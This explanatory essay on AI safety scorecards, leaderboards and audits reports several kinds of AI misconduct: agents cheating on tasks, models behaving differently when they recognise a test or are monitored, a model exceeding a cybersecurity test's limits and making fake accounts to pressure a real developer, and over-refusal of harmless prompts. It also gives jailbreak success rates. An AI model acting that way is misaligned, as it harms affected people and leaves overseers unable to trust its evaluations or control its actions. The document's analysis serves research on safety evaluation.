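Two other projects have rated AI developers' safety practices, but the index draws on both, so neither is a fully independent check on it. AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, assessed what leading developers were doing to prevent extreme risks. According to the July 2026 index, the site was last updated on 15 September 2025. The Institute still uses the site's list of the companies' safety research, but now has to add newer papers and missing companies itself.

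SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates only the frameworks that companies publish. It assesses how well a company identifies risks, sets measurable thresholds, reduces the risks and assigns responsibility for them. In July 2025 the Institute added SaferAI's assessment to its own index. By 2026 the Institute still used SaferAI's categories and some of its evidence, but the Institute's own reviewers did the scoring, which is another reason to be careful when comparing grades across editions.

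SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *Lab Behavior & Industry*. It did so mainly because Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds with descriptions of what a model could do. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic adopt measurable thresholds in December 2025 and again in July 2026. By July, Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy and answered two surveys, but it had not adopted measurable thresholds. Doing so would restrict Anthropic much more than answering a questionnaire, because vague thresholds leave it more freedom to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

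## Does a high place on a safety leaderboard mean a safer model?

Unlike company grades, safety leaderboards depend on what the models themselves do. But "safety" covers many kinds of behaviour, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### What the leaderboards count

Before 2024, evaluators rarely tested leading models on the same safety benchmarks. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that evaluators were testing leading models on only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. The Stanford team tested 24 models on five benchmarks, covering risks such as violence, fraud and deception, and published the results in one table.

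AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots on safety. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that the test covers only a fixed list of hazards and uses single, artificial prompts. The test therefore can't show whether a model starts giving unsafe answers during a long conversation.

The newer leaderboards put models under more pressure. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched one in July 2026 that estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get past a model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a jailbreak as any technique that does this. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on at least three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biological or cyber attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, report these results:

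| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | In 500 attempts designed by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a lower bound. When none of 1,000 random attempts works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. The automated scoring also missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a hand-checked sample, so the real counts are probably higher.

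Two more leaderboards appeared on 1 December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines five evaluations of whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones into an index. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks, including tests for flattery, help with chemical and biological weapons, and how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Arena had added a table of agents' safety in October.

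Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security, found that 1.4% of single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would succeed at least once about 51% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer might ban the attacker first, but a model that rarely fails on a single attempt still offers limited protection against someone persistent.

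### How the scoring rule steers developers

If a leaderboard counted only refusals, a model that refused every request would come first. FAR.AI's table has this weakness because its score doesn't depend on how a model treats harmless requests. Artificial Analysis avoids it by averaging the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to refusals.

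In *RefusalBench*, a test that uses prompts about biological research, nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts. Of these nine, Grok 4.20 refused only 3% of harmless prompts, while Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused 91%. The table below assumes that both refused exactly 95% of dangerous prompts. For illustration, it counts refusing dangerous prompts twice as much as answering harmless ones.

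| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score for refusals alone | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything (invented) | 100% | 0% | 100 | 67 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95% | 9% | 95 | 66 |
| Grok 4.20 | 95% | 97% | 95 | 96 |
| Weak safeguards (invented) | 50% | 97% | 50 | 66 |

Suppose a developer tightens a filter so that its model refuses one more percentage point of harmful requests. If the score counts only refusals of harmful requests, it rises no matter how many harmless requests the filter also blocks. The weighted score rises only if the filter blocks less than two extra percentage points of harmless requests.

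Models that behave very differently can still get nearly the same weighted score. Three of the four models in the table score 66 or 67, but one of these refuses every request and another helps with half of the harmful ones. A hospital laboratory and a police force would presumably disagree about which of those two models is worse.

Publishing the two figures separately avoids this problem. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) does so for 542 biology prompts. It also repeats the test after models are released, which can reveal changes that a ranking based on launch tests would miss. Most models' scores stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

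### What a developer could neglect

Every leaderboard leaves something out. FAR.AI tested models in chats, not as agents carrying out multi-step tasks. It left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and it didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. The index from Artificial Analysis omits bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right response often depends on judgement or context, though the company plans to add more areas. For now, a developer could let its model become more manipulative without the model's score on that index falling.

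Gray Swan covers more of these behaviours, and models rank differently from one benchmark to the next. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates of cheating in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case of cheating, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. Google's newest models, however, were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

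xAI's Grok 4.7 shows how much the choice of test can matter. It came third, with 93.31 points, in an edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a ranking of models' resistance to attack by the research arm of a security company. On Gray Swan's cheating test it came second from last, cheating in 50.9% of runs. Both results may be accurate. A model can refuse to help an attacker and still cut corners when an honest user gives it a job.

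Testing conditions can also affect a model's rank. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, which may include safety filters, but runs open-weight models without such filters. This makes sense for measuring what an attacker could do, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters off. The results are less useful to a business that plans to run an open-weight model with its own filters.

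None of this shows that a developer has neglected unscored work. A developer would have to care a good deal about its rank to neglect it, and these leaderboards are very new.

### Safety or general ability?

A developer could also rank higher on some safety leaderboards just by building a more capable model. Richard Ren and colleagues examined this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024), using the word to mean presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

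"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" compares models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. It uses a standard statistical method to find the single scale that best summarises scores on several ability tests. This scale captured about three-quarters of the variation in those scores. Around half of the safety benchmarks examined were closely tied to it. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. On other benchmarks, scores fell as general ability rose. For example, more capable models did worse on a benchmark that counted knowledge of dangerous subjects as a risk, because they knew more about those subjects.

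A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general capability. If more capable models really do repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit. But a developer can't cite a higher score as evidence of extra work on safety, because the score would probably have risen as the model became more capable.

Results from 2026 suggest that this worry applies less to tests of resistance to attack. F5 Labs (2026) reported in June that capability no longer predicted security on its leaderboard. A month later, it reported that the latest flagship models scored between roughly 38% and 53% on capability, while their security scores ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. The narrow range of capability partly explains the weak relationship, because it makes a correlation harder to see. But it doesn't explain why security differed so much. Developers had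 probably put very different amounts of work into safeguards.

These findings suggest that capability alone won't take a model to the top of a security leaderboard. They don't overturn *Safetywashing*, which used older models and many other kinds of benchmark. Scores on a test of moral judgement, for example, could still rise with capability as much as they did in 2024.

### Did poor results lead to better safeguards?

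Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the top models in FAR.AI's table to more than a year of work on several layers of defence, so the table itself did not cause it. In May 2025 Anthropic had introduced classifiers to block dangerous exchanges, and that July OpenAI had introduced layered defences for an agent.

There was some improvement at the bottom of the table before FAR.AI published anything. When experts designed the attempts, they found ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in every other area. Neither Google nor xAI seems to have replied publicly to the results.

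FAR.AI promised to add new models as they came out, and testing later versions of Grok and Gemini with the same attacks would be the best way to see whether they had improved. Evidence from other raters is mixed:

- Grok rose from 16.25 points for version 4.3 to 93.31 for version 4.7 on F5 Labs' leaderboard. Scores there can move a lot between editions. F5 Labs reported that three of Alibaba's models had lost between 11 and 18 points in one update. But Grok's gain of 77 points is far larger. The entry for version 4.7 is also labelled "High", which probably refers to how much the model reasons before answering. Timm and colleagues note that more reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak, so some of the gain could come from that setting.
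- 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings*, which uses attacks that security researchers have confirmed, listed Grok and Google's Flash as the two most jailbroken families of models over six months in 2026. A six-month average can hide a recent improvement.
- Gemini 4 Neon gave way to chemical weapons requests about four times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra on Gray Swan's test, and to biological ones about twice as often. Google's models therefore still seem weaker than OpenAI's here, but this doesn't show whether Gemini has improved since version 3.1 Pro.

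Grok probably got harder to jailbreak between July and its third-place ranking, but that doesn't show that any leaderboard caused the change. xAI had other reasons to improve its safeguards, including new laws and the risk of a scandal.

There is somewhat better evidence that developers respond when a rater tells them about a fault. FAR.AI found that many leading models would, if asked, try to persuade simulated users of harmful ideas, such as joining extremist groups, and it disclosed the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI's own account, reports that later models from all three companies tried this far less often, with the rate falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases. The timing is consistent with the disclosure having prompted the change, but OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, was a new model, and the company might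 have fixed the problem anyway. FAR.AI also told the companies about specific failures, which are easier to act on than a low rank.

A top place doesn't prove that a model is safe. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that US government auditors got such plans from all four in covert tests in spring 2026, though the auditors may have used older models than FAR.AI did.

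### Models that recognise a test

Like developers, a model can react to being measured, by behaving differently when it recognises a test. This resembles the Hawthorne effect, except that a rater can run the same model thousands of times to look for it.

Suppose a model cheats on 1% of the tasks it recognises as tests and on 10% of all other tasks. If it recognises half the tasks on a leaderboard, its measured cheating rate will be 5.5%. If its successor cheats at the same two rates but recognises 96% of the tasks, its measured rate will be about 1.4%. The successor will move up the leaderboard without anyone gaming the test, even though both models would cheat on 10% of tasks in ordinary use.

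The cheating rates are invented, but the 96% is close to what the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has observed. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored.

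The 96% doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because it suspected a test. A model can notice that a situation looks artificial and still act as it otherwise would. It might also suspect a test during real work, in which case the suspicion wouldn't distinguish tests from ordinary use.

Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring an effect. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether the model's treating the situation as a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no indication of whether this made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

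Recognising a test could make a model behave more safely or less safely. In July 2026 an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, acted outside the limits of an AISI cybersecurity test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it created fake accounts to pressure a real software developer (AISI, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

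Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the model describes the setting as simulated in its reasoning. Good behaviour in a test the model has recognised is weaker evidence, because it may not carry over to ordinary use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the cause was better training or the models recognising the test.

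Evaluators could check whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior by giving it the same task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one that closely resembles real work. If the model cheats equally often in both, recognition probably matters little. If it cheats more in the realistic version, its place on a leaderboard is too high. The comparison is most needed for tests of agents, such as Gray Swan's cheating benchmark. It matters less for direct requests for help with a weapon, since a model trying to pass the test and one trying to prevent harm should both refuse.

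## Can a scorecard be designed to limit gaming?

People who build tests often think better measures would prevent most of the harm. Wohnig and colleagues want AI benchmarks that are "robust by construction", so that they don't depend on developers' goodwill. Others expect every fix to lead to new gaming. "It's a continual game," Sauder said of law school rankings in an article on the education website GSRA (2016). One careers director had told Espeland and Sauder that counsellors might ask unemployed graduates to paint nails in a beauty salon until the school had reported its employment figures. U.S. News and the American Bar Association then tightened their rules, so a salon job no longer counts the same as one at a law firm.

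Both sides can be right about this case, because the new rule made one easy trick less useful without ending gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan's homework example suggests that a rater only has to make gaming less rewarding than real improvement, not impossible.

Espeland objected to numbered positions because they imply a precision that doesn't exist. She saw the most pressure at schools that could come either 49th or 51st, which would do almost anything to stay in the top 50. Sauder proposed comparing schools only with others that have a similar mission, though somebody would have to assign the schools to groups. He also wanted several rankings to compete, though a school could then advertise the most favorable one. He had little hope of reform.

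### Standards, ranks and bands

An organisation can improve and still drop in a ranking. World Bank managers altered China's Doing Business data in 2017 because China's rank was about to fall even though its score had risen. If the Bank had graded countries against a fixed standard, the higher score would have counted as progress and managers would have had less reason to tamper with the data. A ranking also puts some model first even if every model on it is unsafe.

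The Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard of AI models' safety results, grades models against fixed standards. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 grades from F- to A+, each tied to a range of scores, so a model's grade doesn't depend on how the others did. But the rater has to decide what counts as good, and the standard can become too easy. By the end of 1998 the average Los Angeles restaurant scored about 90, enough for an A. A restaurant with an A also has little reason to get cleaner, whereas the leader of a ranking has a reason to keep improving because it can always be overtaken.

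Bands usefully hide differences too small to mean anything. *The Ladder* includes an example from a Kaggle contest to predict the quality of photographs. Blum and Hardt took the top ten entries on the public leaderboard and compared them on data that had not been used to select them. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they could distinguish only two of the other nine from the leader.

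Grouping scores into bands makes the cutoffs more important. Los Angeles restaurant inspectors gave suspiciously many scores of exactly 90, the minimum for an A, and a trivial change could drop a law school a whole tier. A rater can avoid this by publishing scores with margins of error and treating scores whose margins overlap as tied. Then no single point decides a grade, though readers may ignore the margins.

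### One total or several scores

As in the AI Safety Index, overall grades in the Systemic Risk Index can hide weak results. Anthropic's models get a B+ overall, with an A- for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and a C+ for harmful manipulation.

Averaging hides weak answers in the same way. Emmerson and colleagues gave the models each request in several wordings and in simulated work settings. When they counted only the worst response to each request, the 18 models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points. An attacker who can keep rewording a request cares about the worst response, while the average is more relevant to most other users.

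The dashboard also lets readers decide how much a model's general capability should count against it, on the theory that a more capable model can do more damage. It combines a safety score *s* with a capability score *c*, both out of 100, using a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Suppose one model scores 80 for safety and 70 for capability, and another scores 60 and 30. If capability doesn't count (*w* = 0), the first model leads 80 to 60. At *w* = 0.5, it trails 49 to 65. A reader who moves the slider can see that the ranking depends on the chosen weight.

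Developers can't aim at a total as easily when readers choose different weights, although they can still advertise the weights that suit them best. Readers also have to do more work to interpret separate scores. In a survey of 21 volunteers who had tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it didn't represent. The survey used a small convenience sample and measured only what people thought they had understood.

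### Keeping indicators or changing them

If a scorecard's indicators stay the same, people can compare one year with the next, but companies also have time to find the easiest way to satisfy each one. Changing the indicators gives companies less time to do this but makes scores harder to compare. Later scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, are hard to compare with earlier ones because its indicators were rewritten.

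As a compromise, Wohnig and colleagues propose replacing a fixed share of a benchmark's questions in every round. If a rater replaced the oldest fifth each year, consecutive editions would share 80% of their questions and no question would last more than five years. This would also help detect gaming. If a model improved on the old questions but not on new ones of similar difficulty, its developer had probably tuned it to the test or let it see the answers. The hard part is making sure the new questions are of similar difficulty.

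Unpredictable indicators work less well in scorecards of companies. A rater that wants companies to publish their whistleblowing policies has to tell them so, because a surprise indicator can't motivate them in advance. Scorecards therefore need a stable, public core set of indicators, and any unpredictability has to be in how the rater checks companies' claims.

### Public or private questions

Anyone can rerun a public test and look for mistakes in it, but its questions may end up in training data. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason. Outsiders then have to trust that the questions are fair and that Gray Swan has marked the answers correctly. Wohnig and colleagues warn that private tests shift authority to whoever runs them.

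One proposal is for raters to publish questions and answers after retiring them. Before a test, the rater would also publish a hash, a short code computed from the questions and answers. Once both were public, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the rater hadn't changed the questions or answers. This wouldn't show that the test was a good one.

Private test questions may not stay private from developers. A rater who tests a proprietary model through its developer's service has to send the questions to the developer's servers, as happens with prompts on Arena. Wohnig and colleagues want to run models in a sealed environment, but companies that keep their models' weights secret would probably resist this.

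### Revealing less with each submission

An attacker can learn a test's answers from scores alone. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) gives an example with 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits random guesses and reverses every set of answers that scores below 50%, so each set is slightly better than chance. The attacker then combines the sets by majority vote. Within 1,000 submissions, the displayed score rises from 50% to 80%, although the attacker would still get only about half of any new questions right.

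Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm to limit what competitors can learn this way. It works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a margin, such as one percentage point.
2. A team submits its answers, and the organiser scores them against the hidden ones.
3. If the score beats the team's displayed best by more than the margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest point.
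4. If it doesn't, the leaderboard goes on showing the old score.

A leaderboard can limit gaming by raising a team's displayed score only when a new entry beats it by at least one point, and by rounding the new score to the nearest point. If a team's displayed score is 80% and its next entry gets 80.6%, the team will still see 80%. If the entry after that gets 81.4%, the team will see 81%. Changing one answer in a thousand moves a score by only a tenth of a point, so a competitor can't work out the answers one at a time. The displayed score can also rise only about a hundred times, however many entries the team submits, and from every other entry the team learns only that it hasn't clearly improved.

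Blum and Hardt proved that, with high probability, the displayed score will stay close to the true score of the team's best entry, even if the team chooses each entry after seeing all its earlier results. The limit on the error grows with the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of test questions. Going from a thousand submissions to a million raises that limit by only about 26%. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with the square root of *k*, so the same increase in submissions could multiply it by about 32 if scores had no ceiling.

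In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden answers, the Ladder's scores were only slightly too high, while those on a standard Kaggle leaderboard soon became badly inflated. Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real submissions from the photograph contest. The only changes in the public top ten were among fifth, sixth and seventh place. The contestants had hardly overfitted, so this shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but it doesn't show that the Ladder would correct the rankings in a corrupted one.

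The simplest version of the Ladder assumes that each team has one account. Zheng shows that the guarantee weakens as a competitor opens more accounts, and that the Ladder gives no protection if every submission comes from a new one. Exact ranks also let someone with two accounts make each overtake the other, one correct answer at a time, until both have nearly every answer right. A secure leaderboard therefore has to show close competitors as tied, which is another reason to use bands.

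The guarantee also requires many questions. As a rough guide, Zheng gives 1,000 for scores accurate to ten percentage points and a million for scores accurate to one. These figures assume the cleverest possible attacker, so smaller tests may be enough in practice. The whole Systemic Risk Index has 1,188 items, far too few to guarantee accuracy to one point.

More fundamentally, the Ladder controls only what the rater reveals, while AI developers choose much of what the public sees. It can't stop a developer from running a public benchmark on its own computers as often as it likes, or testing many private variants as Meta did on Arena, and then publishing only the best result. A rule requiring developers to register each model before testing it and publish every score would do more, if anyone could enforce it. A scorecard of company policies has no hidden answers to protect, because companies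 already know what earns points.

### Who pays, who gives access and who chooses the categories

Even a careful rater has a conflict of interest if it depends on money from those it rates. Arena sells analyses to developers on its leaderboard, and the World Bank sold advice to governments it ranked. Charging readers or relying on donations avoids this conflict, but donors and nonprofits have their own views on what a good company looks like.

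Access can be as valuable to an assessor as money. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually give outsiders private information under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can then influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. An assessor who wants access to the next model also has a reason to soften criticism of the current one.

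Companies can also influence a rating by helping to choose its categories. Artificial Analysis launched its safety index alongside a list of risks it had developed with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both build AI models. Two dozen other organisations supported the work, including the developers AI21 and Nous Research, and Gray Swan, which runs its own safety leaderboard. The index began with the harms that these industry partners said concerned them most.

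There is a good case for this cooperation. Companies that build and buy AI see failures that outsiders miss, and they are more likely to use a rating if they agree with its categories. Starting with harms that nearly everyone condemns also means readers mostly agree on what a good score is.

A partner could keep its own weaknesses out of a rating without anyone altering a score. The index leaves out manipulation, for example, and Emmerson and colleagues found that seven of the nine developers on their dashboard did worse on manipulation than on any other risk. Nvidia and Microsoft weren't among the nine, and there is no evidence that any partner asked for the omission. The index may also leave out manipulation because it is hard to judge. When Emmerson and colleagues rewrote test prompts, a human checker was least likely to agree that the new version tested the same harm if the prompt was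 about manipulation.

Artificial Analysis could publish which categories each partner proposed and which ones it rejected, which would make the partners' influence much easier to judge.

### What outside auditors can see

Most raters see only what companies publish or tell them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting auditors also see models' internal workings, training processes and records of decisions, and interview staff. They could then check whether people follow a policy, which is what a scorecard is worst at.

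An auditor can also tell a company every requirement in advance but not which ones it will check. Suppose a company has 40 required safety procedures and ten exist only on paper. An auditor who picks five at random and investigates them properly has a 78% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

Audits have their own weaknesses. Power complained that auditors often check paperwork instead of the work itself, and Brundage and colleagues worry that AI audits could likewise become a box-ticking exercise. They propose four levels of assurance but don't think the top two are feasible yet. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks if the company changes its model.

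The company being audited usually pays the auditor, so it can shop around for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a separate body to oversee auditors. Several of the researchers work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in more audits, though these safeguards would also restrict their employers.

### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

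Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They made the commitment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the companies' leaders signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

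Under the accord, each company will partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Taken literally, this means auditors would check only whether the controls work as designed, so a company with weak controls could pass if they did.

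The White House's later statement is broader. It describes the companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. It's unclear whether this gives auditors a wider job or just summarises the original one.

The timetable is consistent with either reading. By 31 December each company should also have an internal safety team and a plan for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due, so at first an auditor may have no agreed standard to apply. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

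The auditors will report to an independent committee of each company's board, which the companies aim to convene by the end of January. The accord's sentence about auditors doesn't give them a right to particular evidence or require anyone to publish their findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does have these gaps. Under its terms, a company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree to a narrow audit that customers later mistake for a general endorsement.

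Unpublished audits could still make companies safer, because a board that learns of a serious fault can order staff to fix it. But they won't help outsiders compare companies. If a scorecard gave a point just for having an external auditor, all six companies could earn it quickly, even if the auditors were allowed to see very little. A better indicator would be whether the company publishes a summary of the audit, including its scope, main findings and any other business the auditor does with the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest redacted public reports of this kind, with the full version going to the board and sometimes to regulators.
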